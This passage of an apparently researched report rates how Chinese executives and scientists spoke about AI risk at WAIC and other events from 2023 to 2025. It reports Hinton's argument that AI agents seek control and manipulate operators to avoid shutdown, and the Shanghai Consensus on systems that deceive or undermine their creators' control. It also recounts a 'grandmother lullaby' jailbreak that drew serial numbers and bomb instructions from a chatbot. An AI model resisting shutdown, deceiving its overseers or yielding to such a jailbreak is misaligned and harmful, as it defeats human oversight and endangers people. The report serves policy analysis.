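The commitments that developers from several countries made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are a better test of company promises. Each signatory had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The companies also agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

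Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris and help build an international consensus. MLex reported that 01.AI, the start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had become the second Chinese signatory by early February.

AI Frontiers wrote later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the Seoul promises, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks. The institute could not tell how far two of the five had put theirs into practice.

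The Chinese and Seoul commitments have a lot in common, including risk assessment, testing and openness about a model's limits. AI Frontiers says the Chinese version closely mirrors the Seoul one, but it leaves out the two strictest requirements, which are to publish a plan for severe risks and to hold back a model that is too dangerous. A company that signed only the Chinese commitments could keep them all without doing what Zhipu and 01.AI had promised under the Seoul ones.

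The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a detailed Chinese framework for severe AI risks, which appeared at the 2025 conference. Companies could choose whether to adopt it.

### A StepFun co-founder signs a warning

Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, gave the clearest endorsement of level 3 language by a Chinese company figure in Shanghai that year by signing the Shanghai Consensus, which warns that future AI systems may "deceive humans and escape our control". The statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and foreign experts held from 22 to 25 July, just before WAIC opened. Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, lists Zhu as a signatory alongside scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

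Zhu's signature is stronger evidence than a vague remark on stage, because the statement is specific about the danger and Zhu chose to support it publicly. It is also striking because Zhu works at StepFun, whose chief executive, Jiang Daxin, had promoted AGI a year earlier without any reported mention of danger.

But Zhu was one signatory among many, and the published list does not show who wrote the text or how much Zhu contributed. Signing a joint statement also takes less courage than giving a speech to customers and officials, because signatories do not have to defend the warning alone or answer questions about what it means for their company.

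By signing the statement, Zhu called on frontier developers to provide assurances that their systems are safe, a demand that would in effect apply to Zhu's own firm, StepFun. There is no sign that StepFun agreed to it, and the company had not joined CAICT's much milder commitments. The signature therefore shows what one co-founder was willing to endorse, but does not earn the mark for accepting a limit on the firm.

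Three months later, in October 2025, Zhipu chief executive Zhang Peng went further by signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement was not connected with WAIC. Of the eight AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), only Zhipu had a member of its leadership among the signatories.

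## Who gave the strongest warnings in Shanghai in 2025?

On 26 July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the first keynote speaker at the Main Forum, told the audience that AI agents would try to gain control and that people would struggle to switch them off. His speech was plainly level 3. Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto whose work on neural networks in the 1980s laid the basis for today's AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

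The head of a state-affiliated think tank and a Chinese engineer who had briefed the country's top leaders in April also named severe dangers that day.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton called his speech "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" and began with how language models work. 宋 and 陈 reported in the trade newspaper China Electronics News that he contrasted two traditions in AI. One treats intelligence as reasoning, in which a machine applies rules to symbols. The other starts from biology and treats learning in a neural network as the basis of intelligence.

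Hinton compared words to Lego bricks with many dimensions. A language model adjusts the features of each word until they fit the words around it. He thought people understand sentences in much the same way, and that models make things up through the same kind of loose association as human thought. If he is right, these systems do something close to thinking, and there is no obvious reason they would stop at human level.

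He then turned to agents. Jin and Qian report in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (2025) that he said an agent will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give it, and will seek more control to achieve them. Nobody has to program it to want these things. For example, an agent that manages a company's orders cannot do so if someone switches it off, and it can do the job better with access to more of the company's systems.

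Hinton said it was unrealistic to think people could simply shut such an agent down, because it would persuade its operators not to. He said people would be like three-year-olds dealing with adults, "and manipulating a three-year-old is very easy".

His best-known comparison was to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The cub is cute, but the owner must be sure it won't kill them when it grows up. The owner can either get rid of it or train it not to attack. "For AI, we have no way to eliminate it," he said, which leaves only training. He probably meant that AI is too useful to give up, since he also called its value in medicine, education and climate work irreplaceable.

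The argument is stronger for an agent that works for weeks with many tools than for a program that answers one question and stops, which has little use for survival. The tiger comparison is also imperfect because a tiger is born with its instincts, whereas an AI system gets its tendencies from training. Developers may therefore have more influence over what an AI system becomes, and Hinton's own remedy depends on that influence.

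He proposed an international community of national AI safety institutes and research networks that would work out how to raise an AI that does not want to take control. He compared this to bringing up a child, saying that people disagree about how to make a child clever but everyone wants the child to be good. In an interview at the conference, he told Jin and Qian that each country should do its own research and share the results. He expected governments to cooperate because none of them wants AI to take over, even if their interests conflict elsewhere.

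This works best if a country can share a safety method without revealing how to build a more capable system. That isn't always possible. Training on human feedback, for instance, makes models both better behaved and more useful to customers. Governments might therefore hold back some of the most valuable safety research, although they could still share tests and reports of dangerous behaviour.

### What official accounts kept and left out

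Hinton met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, on the morning of 24 July, according to TMTPost (2025). Andrew Yao, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft, also attended. The official English summary, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), mentions no danger. Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and said he wanted to steer it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction". The visitors praised Shanghai's progress on innovation, industry and governance.

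Concordia AI quotes the guests slightly more fully, as saying that AI's "opportunities come with challenges" and that progress "must be balanced with safety". Both remarks are level 1.

During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to Concordia AI's account of the official readout, Hinton said that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control". Long replied that China attached great importance to both development and safety. The readout does not list the risks. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in private, which is likely given how much he said about it in public. It is not known what the officials thought of it.

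Chinese newspapers differed in how they covered his keynote. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reported that the challenge was to make AI extremely intelligent yet content to assist people, and that countries should share research on keeping it benign. It left out the tiger and the struggle over the off switch. 宋 and 陈, by contrast, told Chinese readers that AGI might get out of control and cause a disaster. Reporters could evidently print the warning, but People's Daily chose a gentler version.

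### The Chinese warnings

Zheng Nanning, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, described four stages of AI development at the Main Forum. In the first, people wrote knowledge and rules into machines. In the second, people picked out features of the data for machines to learn from. In the third, the present stage, machines learn directly from raw data. Zheng expected systems in the fourth stage to be "intent-driven", meaning they would take a goal from a person, form a plan and work with other AI agents. He thought this stage would bring AGI.

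One of Zheng's slides was about safety. He said that AI already showed some ability to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". If each system trains a better successor, people have less time to examine one before the next arrives. Zheng also warned that countries and companies that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight and make their systems harder to explain.

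Zheng's warning drew attention because he had briefed the Politburo on AI in April. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on the risks of the most advanced systems. It is unclear whether China's leaders had already heard the same warning, because nobody has published what, if anything, he told them about loss of control. Xi Jinping's first known mention of the subject came a year later, at the 2026 conference, according to DigiChina.

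The evidence for Zheng's warning is also weaker than the evidence for Hinton's. 宋 and 陈 described Zheng's four stages but left out his safety slide, so the evidence for the warning comes from Concordia AI's account. Concordia AI is a safety organisation and is more likely than most listeners to notice one slide about danger.

Yu Xiaohui, head of the think tank CAICT, spoke that afternoon at the plenary on development and safety. He called AI's rapid progress a "double-edged sword" and said people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning is also level 3, although it concerns misuse rather than the loss of control that Hinton and Zheng described.

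Yu is better placed than a university professor to turn a concern into a test that companies must take, because CAICT helps write standards. But CAICT's own written account of the plenary, which Secrss reposted, doesn't mention these weapons, and neither do the company commitments.

Andrew Yao was less dramatic than in 2024, when he spoke of a threat to human existence. He told Yicai at the conference that AGI was arriving faster than expected, whereas two years earlier he had thought it a long way off (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He worried that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A programmer can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never help a criminal.

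### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's levels and red lines

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, spoke at the plenary on scientific frontiers. In 2024 he had proposed that safety and capability should rise together, and in 2025 he suggested five levels of AGI, L1 to L5, with a safety standard for each. Concordia AI describes only L4 in any detail. An L4 system, or "Architect", would outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields, and to stay safe it should be able to reflect on its own behaviour as it evolves.

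Zhou's proposal is a fragile safeguard if it is the main one. A system that deceives its developers could also give them a false account of its reflections, so someone outside the system would still have to check. Zhou said more about what a safe system should be like than about how to tell whether a system is safe.

The laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is more useful for checking. It covers seven areas of severe risk:

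- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical dangers;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI that carries out AI research without control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between systems.

The framework sets "red lines" that a system must not cross and early warning indicators that should alert developers before it does. A developer who adopted the framework would have to look for particular dangerous abilities, which the Action Plan's general call for risk testing does not require. In a separate technical report, researchers tested 18 leading models against both the red lines and the indicators.

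The laboratory also presented a reasoning model trained with safety as an explicit aim, and a project to mathematically verify code written by AI agents. Verification could supply some of the guarantees Yao wanted, but proving that code works correctly does not prove that the agent that wrote it is safe.

Some of the laboratory's daily work deals with much more ordinary faults. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students from three Shanghai universities at its workstations, using automated attacks to test well-known language models. One test uses a prompt about the geography of the nonexistent "Azkaban Desert", presumably to see whether the model will make up an answer.

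The official reports covered little of Zhou's safety work. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) includes "security technology architectures" in a list of seven areas in which the laboratory announced results, and reports no warning from anyone. People's Daily covered his view that developers should build safety in from the start instead of adding it later, but it seems to have reversed his slogan, so that "making AI safe" replaces "creating safe AI".

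### The Shanghai Consensus

The strongest joint warning was the Shanghai Consensus, the statement on deception and loss of control that a StepFun co-founder signed. It came out of a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Safe AI Forum organized the meeting. The signatories say some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they cite examples.

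IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* sets out three requests:

- Developers should have to give assurances that advanced models are safe, through rigorous evaluations, attempts to make the models misbehave, and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks.
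- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design.

Members of the group had said most of this before. At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, asked developers to show that their approach was safe before training or deploying a system. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, added that if they could not, they should not build it (from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against AI that replicates or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

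In Venice that September, they described AI safety as a global public good and asked for agreements on emergencies. Their statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also suggests how countries might enforce the rules, for example by letting only compliant companies sell in their markets.

The Shanghai statement differs from earlier ones mainly in its evidence. Those described the extreme risks as largely in the future, while this one presents case studies of systems that already resist their developers' control. It is also narrower than the Beijing statement, concentrating on deception and loss of control rather than weapons. Misbehaving in a test does not show that a system can escape, but such cases make Hinton's argument harder to dismiss as speculation. The scientists returned to misuse in their 2026 London Declaration, warning that small groups with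 little technical skill would soon have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, as reported in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

The 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement include Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Two are from CAICT. One of them, Wei Kai, runs its AI institute and chairs a working group of the alliance behind the company commitments. At least two senior CAICT staff were evidently willing to endorse a much blunter warning than the one CAICT asked companies to sign.

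Zhou Bowen attended the dialogue, but his name is not among the signatories, who include two scientists from his laboratory. The two signatories from Chinese companies were StepFun's Zhu Yibo and Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, whose business includes AI security.

The scientists then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS does not name the executives or report what they said. Still, some company leaders had heard the warning about loss of control directly from the scientists, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the leaders' silence.

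### A new plenary in a familiar programme

The number of safety and governance forums on the conference programme rose only from 15 to 16. That does not support the claim in Gelonghui's *WAIC 2025* (2025), an article on an investor news site, that "urgency replaced optimism" at the conference.

Safety became more prominent at the conference in 2025, when it had its own plenary. Four Turing Award winners took part in the three-hour session. It was the first major public event for its organiser, CnAISDA, since the association's debut in France in February. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called the association's emergence a pivotal moment for how China governs the most advanced AI, but saw substantial challenges for it at home.

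The session had clear official approval. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, opened it by calling for global consensus on safety. Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre under the national planning agency, said that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed that support before. Huo also cited Zhou's 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking about safety.

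Safety was less prominent at the ministers' meeting, which more than 30 countries and international organisations attended. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke about inclusive development and closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. The ministers discussed risk prevention and control, but the official readout did not emphasise them.

### Who warned, and from what position

The table sorts the main speakers and the two company signatories by role. The ratings cover only what the press, Concordia AI or the companies reported.

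| Name | Role | Where | Danger named | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Foreign laureate | Main Forum | Agents that seek control and resist shutdown | 3 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Foreign laureate | Main Forum | Safety was prominent, but details are lacking | Unrated |
| Eric Schmidt | Foreign company head | Main Forum | Weapons, self-replication | 3 |
| Zheng Nanning | Academician | Main Forum | Self-improvement beyond human control | 3 |
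| Andrew Yao | Academician | Main Forum, interview | Lack of theoretical guarantees | 1 (3 as signatory) |
| Yu Xiaohui | State institute | Safety plenary | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | 3 |
| Zhou Bowen | State institute | Science plenary | None in the reported speech | 1 (3 in his laboratory's framework) |
| Yan Junjie | Chinese company | Main Forum | None | 0 |
| Xu Li | Chinese company | Main Forum | Traffic collisions | 2 |
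| Zhu Yibo | Chinese company | Shanghai Consensus | Deception, loss of control | 3 as signatory |
| Tian Tian | Chinese company | Shanghai Consensus | Deception, loss of control | 3 as signatory |

Schmidt was unusual because he was a sitting company head who used level 3 language on the Main Forum stage. In a conversation with Harry Shum, formerly of Microsoft, he said that China and the United States should compete but agree on red lines for dangers such as self-replicating AI. By then he was running a rocket company, Relativity Space, and Hinton had left Google and Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu. Several of the people with industry experience who warned most openly therefore no longer represented a large AI developer.

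The two Chinese speakers in the table who reached level 3 on stage were Zheng and Yu, one of whom worked for a university and the other for a state-affiliated institute. A foreign guest's fame may have given him extra freedom to speak, but that cannot explain what Zheng and Yu said, so the subject itself was not off limits on these stages. Company heads may still have had less freedom than state employees, since they need the internet regulator's approval for their products, and they certainly had more to lose if they put off customers.

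The people who warned had interests of their own. CAICT gets more work if companies need more tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wants more money for safety research. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who had also spoken at the science plenary, said more broadly at another Shanghai conference in September that fear of AI was "exaggerated and stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). That accusation fits Zheng poorly, since he was not known for talking about these risks and gave them a single slide.

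Some company staff may have spoken more frankly in private. Alongside the conference, Concordia AI and several universities and think tanks held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, and people from industry took part. Its rules do not allow participants to reveal who said what.

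## Did Chinese executives speak differently on other stages?

WAIC is both a state event and a trade fair, and either fact could explain why company heads named few dangers there. Their remarks at other conferences with official hosts partly test these explanations. In 2023 the heads of Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360 said a little more about risk at some of those conferences than most executives did at WAIC, though often in general terms. There is much less evidence for a comparison with events outside China. Baidu's Robin Li is the only executive for whom this report has sourced remarks from both WAIC and a foreign event within six months of each other.

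| Speaker | Occasion | Format | Danger named | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | Tianjin, May 2023 | Speech | None from AI | 0 |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Tianjin, May 2023 | Speech | None | 0 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Nishan, June 2023 | Speech | "Risk prevention" in general | 1 |
| Daniel Zhang, Alibaba | Nishan, June 2023 | Speech | None specific | 1 |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Nishan, June 2023 | Speech and interview | Data leaks, attacks, untrustworthy answers | 2 |
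| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Beijing, July 2023 | Speech | Unreliable models that are hard to restrain | 1 to 2 |
| Yang Yuanqing, Lenovo | Wuzhen, November 2023 | Speech | Threats to privacy and data | 2 |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Wuzhen, November 2023 | Interview | Hacking, fraud, models that may not stay tools | 3 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Paris, May 2024 | Stage conversation | None | 0 |
| Chen Deli, DeepSeek (researcher) | Wuzhen, November 2025 | Panel | Mass unemployment, social upheaval | 2 |

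### Robin Li on the danger of standing still

Li spoke on 18 May 2023 at the World Intelligence Congress, a state-hosted AI event in Tianjin, seven weeks before that year's WAIC. He said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, as the car had when it put coachmen out of work but created an industry that employs 30 million people in China. Ecns.cn's *AI won't take jobs, but create more* (2023) also quotes him as saying that the greatest danger to mankind was not the uncertainty that innovation brings, and that people would face "all kinds of unpredictable risks" if they stopped inventing and carried on by inertia. Five months later, Xi Jinping's Initiative used the same phrase about AI itself.

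The speech is level 0 because Li mentioned job losses but dismissed them. The comparison with cars depends on people being better than machines at the new jobs, which was true in car factories for a long time but may not be true with AI.

China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) adds that Li described machines picking up skills nobody had programmed into them. He presented this as the reason AI had become so useful.

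Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, spoke at the same event. He announced an era of "super AI" and predicted that every Chinese city and government department would have its own large model, according to China Daily's *360 Security Group founder* (2023). The summary mentions no danger, so he is rated level 0, but this is weak evidence because the summary is only a few sentences long.

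### The same men at Nishan

On 26 June both men spoke at the Nishan Dialogue in Qufu, along with Daniel Zhang (Zhang Yong), who then ran Alibaba. The organiser was the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body whose founders include China's internet registry, its national cyber-emergency centre, Alibaba and Tencent.

The subject was how to build safe and reliable AI, and this time Li talked about risk. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023) reports that he said developers should prioritize preventing risk and that China needed laws, institutions and ethical standards for AI. He also wanted room for experiment and correction, to balance innovation with regulation. *AliCloud, Baidu, and 360 Bosses 'See Eye to Eye'* (Lv and Liu, 2023) calls this a "flaw tolerance and error correction mechanism". Baidu was waiting for the final rules on generative AI at the time, so Li may also have been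 asking the regulator to be patient with mistakes. The speech is level 1 because he named no particular harm.

Zhang said that however powerful machines become, the humans who create them "should always be stronger, better, and wiser", according to Global Times' *Chinese internet companies, scholars gather at birthplace of Confucius* (2023). He cited Confucius's teaching that people should cultivate their morals before seeking success, and said that AI must likewise follow social norms. These remarks are level 1 as well because they describe how things ought to be, not how they might go wrong, though they come close to a warning about machines that surpass people. Less than a week earlier, at an Alibaba conference in Hangzhou, he had told three Nobel-winning economists that generative AI would bring growth and jobs that nobody could yet imagine, Huanqiu reported.

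Zhou was more specific, criticising public models in his speech for data security risks and untrustworthy content. He told Global Times that attackers could mislead a model, that its training data could leak or become contaminated, and that the dangers were greater in finance, law and self-driving cars. He proposed treating AI as a "co-pilot" that makes suggestions while people make the final decision. He also thought smaller models customised for each company or department would solve the reliability problem, and 360 wanted to provide them.

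Zhou posted a photograph of the three men online and commented that they saw "eye to eye". They agreed on the slogans, but only Zhou explained what could go wrong.

Li went from level 0 to level 1 in under six weeks. Both times, the state was a host and the regulator's final rules were still pending. The most obvious difference is the topic, since Tianjin's congress was about innovation and development, while Nishan's was about safety.

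### Zhou Hongyi's warnings

Zhou spoke again on 2 July, four days before WAIC opened, at the Global Digital Economy Conference in Beijing. Its organisers included the industry ministry and the internet regulator, which also host WAIC. He called language models "unreliable" and advised government bodies and companies to "keep LLMs in a cage", separate from their existing business systems. He said the models could be hard to restrain if a company built them into its operations straight away (Shen (2023), in *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be 'kept in a cage'*). Zhou was talking about unreliable software in an office and named no accident or victim, so the remark falls between levels 1 and 2, like Qiao Yu's at WAIC that week.

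At the Internet Security Conference in August, Zhou described a way to get round a chatbot's rules. He said ChatGPT would refuse a request for pirated Windows serial numbers, but would supply ten working ones if a user said that their grandmother used to read them out as a lullaby and asked it to describe the scene. The same trick could get instructions for making a bomb. He also worried that a chatbot might misread a medical scan and report a cancer that was not there. Zhou's examples are level 2, although Huanqiu introduced its report with the newspaper's own warning that out-of-control AI could bring devastating disaster.

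His solution was to use a small model to screen the large model's inputs and outputs. A small model that contains no information about bombs cannot explain how to build one, but it might still miss a cleverly disguised question.

Zhou said at the same event that 360 was testing a model that decides whether a security alert is a real attack, a judgement people had made until then. He said the model was right 96 to 97 percent of the time and that the company could use it once it passed 99 percent. This threshold is the closest any of these executives came to accepting a limit on his own firm. It does not qualify for the separate mark, because 360 chose the target, measured the results and would presumably have wanted an accurate product anyway. Handing this judgement to a model is also in tension with what he had said in June about leaving decisions to people.

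Lenovo's chair and chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, gave a speech at the World Internet Conference's main summit, held in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province, from 8 to 10 November. He said that privacy and data security were among the challenges still to solve, according to Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023). This is a brief level 2 remark about familiar harms.

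Zhou went further in an interview with Huanqiu at the summit. He sorted AI's security problems into three groups:

- In the near term, attackers exploit software flaws or poison a model's training data. He thought these problems were relatively easy to solve.
- In the medium term, a model can help bad people as well as good ones, for example by writing better attack code for a mediocre hacker or emails for a fraudster. He said the built-in guardrails were easy to defeat.
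- In the long term, models may surpass people, and it is an open question whether they would then be content to remain tools.

The last of these is a loss-of-control risk, so the interview reaches level 3. Zhou largely set that risk aside. He said that technology would have to solve the problems it creates, and that nobody should stop developing it because of something that had not happened yet. That advice is reasonable for a flaw that engineers can repair afterwards but much riskier for a system that might resist repair, and Zhou offered no equivalent of his small screening model for such a system.

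His warnings do not seem to have hurt his standing with the organisers. A year later the World Internet Conference made him chair of its first AI committee, and he was the only businessperson elected to such a post, according to *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (任 and 杨, 2024).

Zhou is not typical of Chinese company heads. He sells protection against many of the dangers he describes, as Tencent's Tang Daosheng did at WAIC. There is also no reliable account of Zhou speaking at WAIC in 2023, so we can't tell whether he would have been milder there.

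### A DeepSeek researcher at Wuzhen

DeepSeek barely appeared in public after its chatbot became famous in early 2025. On 7 November that year, it sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli (also called Victor Chen), to the World Internet Conference at Wuzhen, where he joined a panel of six Hangzhou companies known as the "six little dragons". RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the conference as government-organised and quotes Chen as saying he was extremely positive about the technology but viewed "the impact it could have on society negatively". In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, he calls himself "an optimist on technology and a pessimist on society".

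The moderator, Wang Jian, had asked how open-source AI could benefit more people. Chen answered with a forecast, and gave technology companies a different job in each period:

| Period | What Chen expected | What companies should do |
|---|---|---|
| Next 3 to 5 years | A "honeymoon" in which people use AI to do more than either could alone | Spread the technology cheaply |
| 5 to 10 years | AI starts to replace some workers | Warn people which jobs and skills are at risk |
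| 10 to 20 years | AI may replace most jobs and shake the social order | Protect human safety and help rebuild society |

Chen then rejected Robin Li's Tianjin argument. He said that people in the Industrial Revolution invented tools that assisted human intelligence, so new jobs replaced the old ones. This time, he said, they were inventing intelligence itself, which could become smarter than they are. If AI can also learn the new jobs, the history of coachmen and cars is little reason to expect that people will find other work. It is uncertain whether this will happen within Chen's 20 years, and he gave no evidence for the dates.

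Chen did not think anyone could slow AI down, because some company would always press ahead. To make very large profits, a company has to capture the value it creates by replacing workers. He even suggested that the AI revolution would have succeeded when it had replaced the vast majority of human jobs. DeepSeek's founding goal is AGI, so by this reasoning its success would help cause the upheaval he feared. He wanted companies to protect the public from that upheaval but did not say what DeepSeek would give up, so the remarks do not earn the mark for accepting a limit.

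The four-level scale fits Chen's remarks badly. Mass unemployment within 20 years is a future harm and could be far worse than the leaks and scams at level 2. But his remarks stay below level 3 because he did not describe AI escaping human control or helping someone cause a catastrophe. He also said that models should learn continually and on their own in realistic environments, as people do, but did not mention that this could make the models harder to supervise.

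Feng Ji, the founder of the video game company Game Science, probably made the later remarks urging people to embrace AI and ignore alarmist headlines, although they appear under Chen's name in the transcript. Feng had just said that AI brought two challenges but had described only one, and these remarks begin with the second. He had also said that DeepSeek's cheap open models made him more optimistic than Chen.

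Chen does not count as an executive here, although he represented his company on stage. A senior researcher can describe where the technology is going, but normally does not set the firm's strategy, answer to its investors or deal with the regulator on its behalf. DeepSeek could also treat his pessimism as a personal opinion, which it could hardly do with a speech by its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Liang stayed away. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) notes that the other five companies sent their founders.

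Still, predicting social upheaval at a government-organised event took some boldness, especially for a company that Beijing was holding up as a symbol of national strength. The Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that the warning touched on a topic "Beijing has spent years trying to bury". That may be true of unemployment figures, but AI's effect on jobs was not a forbidden subject, since the 2024 Shanghai Declaration included a promise to monitor and reduce it.

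The founders on the panel mostly discussed their products. Huang Xiaohuang of the design software company Many Core did say that large models were already reducing creative office jobs. He said this worried him because his firm would have fewer human customers, so it had decided to start charging machines.

### Robin Li in Paris and Shanghai

On 22 May 2024, six weeks before he spoke at WAIC, Li said at VivaTech, a large technology and start-up event in Paris, that AGI was more than ten years away and that nobody knew how to reach it. NBC Bay Area quotes him as saying he feared that AI was "not improving fast enough". He also complained that no AI application had yet attracted 100 million users. Yicai Global's *AI tech is not improving fast enough, Baidu CEO says* confirms the date and reports that he saw applications as the future of AI. His reported remarks are level 0.

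Li made much the same case for applications in Shanghai, where his speech was also level 0. Futu News reports that in a speech on "the 4th" he also called AI a co-pilot that would not replace people and needed them to supervise it. This was almost certainly the WAIC speech, because it includes his call to focus on applications instead of models. A generous reader could raise the Shanghai speech to level 1 for the remark about supervision. On this evidence, Li was no franker about danger in Paris than in Shanghai, and may have been slightly less frank.

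VivaTech, like WAIC, is a place to do business, so the pair suggests that a commercial audience mattered more to Li than a Chinese official host. But an executive speaking abroad still answers to the Chinese regulator, which can read the foreign press. Li may also have believed what he said. He was still praising unplanned innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2025, but that was seven months after his WAIC speech, just too late to count as a second pair.

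One pair of statements cannot support a general rule. The obvious place to look for more is in interviews and investor calls with the heads of MiniMax, Zhipu, SenseTime, StepFun, Ant and Huawei.

### More risk talk, but mostly general

Chinese executives talked somewhat more about risk at other state events than they did at WAIC in 2023. Six of the nine rated company speakers at that year's WAIC were at level 0, compared with none of the three at Nishan. However, Li and Zhang only reached level 1, and most of the detail came from Zhou. Press coverage also exaggerates the difference, because many of the reports from Nishan and Wuzhen were articles about AI safety that picked out remarks on that subject, while much of the WAIC coverage was about new products.

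Format also made a difference. Zhou's warnings to reporters at Nishan were fuller than those in the published summaries of his speech there, and his only level 3 remark came in an interview about how to guard against AI's dangers. Chen made the forecast in answer to a question. A keynote speaker at WAIC can present a new model for 20 minutes without being asked what it might do wrong.

Zhipu's Zhang Peng took a stronger position than any of these, outside a state event, when he signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. No account of him speaking at WAIC that July has turned up, so his signature can't be compared with a speech there either. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the speeches show everything these executives were willing to say.

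## Did state hosting license bolder talk about risk?

State backing for WAIC grew between 2023 and 2025, but as far as the record shows, the most serious danger any Chinese executive named on its stages stayed at level 2.

| Year | Highest official present | Official text | Highest level by a Chinese executive | Highest level by anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chen Jining, Shanghai party secretary and Politburo member | None | 2 | 3 (foreign guests only) |
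| 2024 | Li Qiang, premier | Shanghai Declaration | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | Global AI Governance Action Plan | 2 on stage, 3 by signature beside the conference | 3 |

A single remark can set a year's highest level, so the other speakers matter too. Six of the nine rated company speakers named no risk in 2023, as did eight of ten in 2024 and four of six in 2025. These numbers are small and depend on what reporters chose to print, but they show no sign that executives became bolder. Chinese scientists did become bolder. Their reported remarks reached level 2 in 2023 and level 3 from 2024 on.

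### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | How it works | When executives should say more | Who should say most | Would executives name risks missing from the official text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The state raises a danger, so executives feel safe discussing it | After a major speech or text | Executives as well as scientists | Yes, sometimes |
| Selection | Organisers book scientists to give warnings and executives to present products | When organisers give them a safety topic | Scientists | Rarely |
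| Repetition | Companies borrow official phrases to show that they agree | Soon after a speech or text | Companies that depend on officials | No |
| Business interest | Naming a danger helps to sell a product or ward off a rule | When they have something to sell or a rule to fear | Companies that sell protection | Yes, if it pays |
| Worldwide trend | Concern grows everywhere as AI improves | At about the same time in every country and venue | Everyone | Yes, if experts abroad discuss them |

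Several of these explanations could be true at once. Business interest is hard to test because it can explain both why a company talks about a danger that its product prevents and why it keeps quiet about one that would put customers off. It is more useful for predicting which dangers an executive will mention.

### Did executives say more after the state had spoken?

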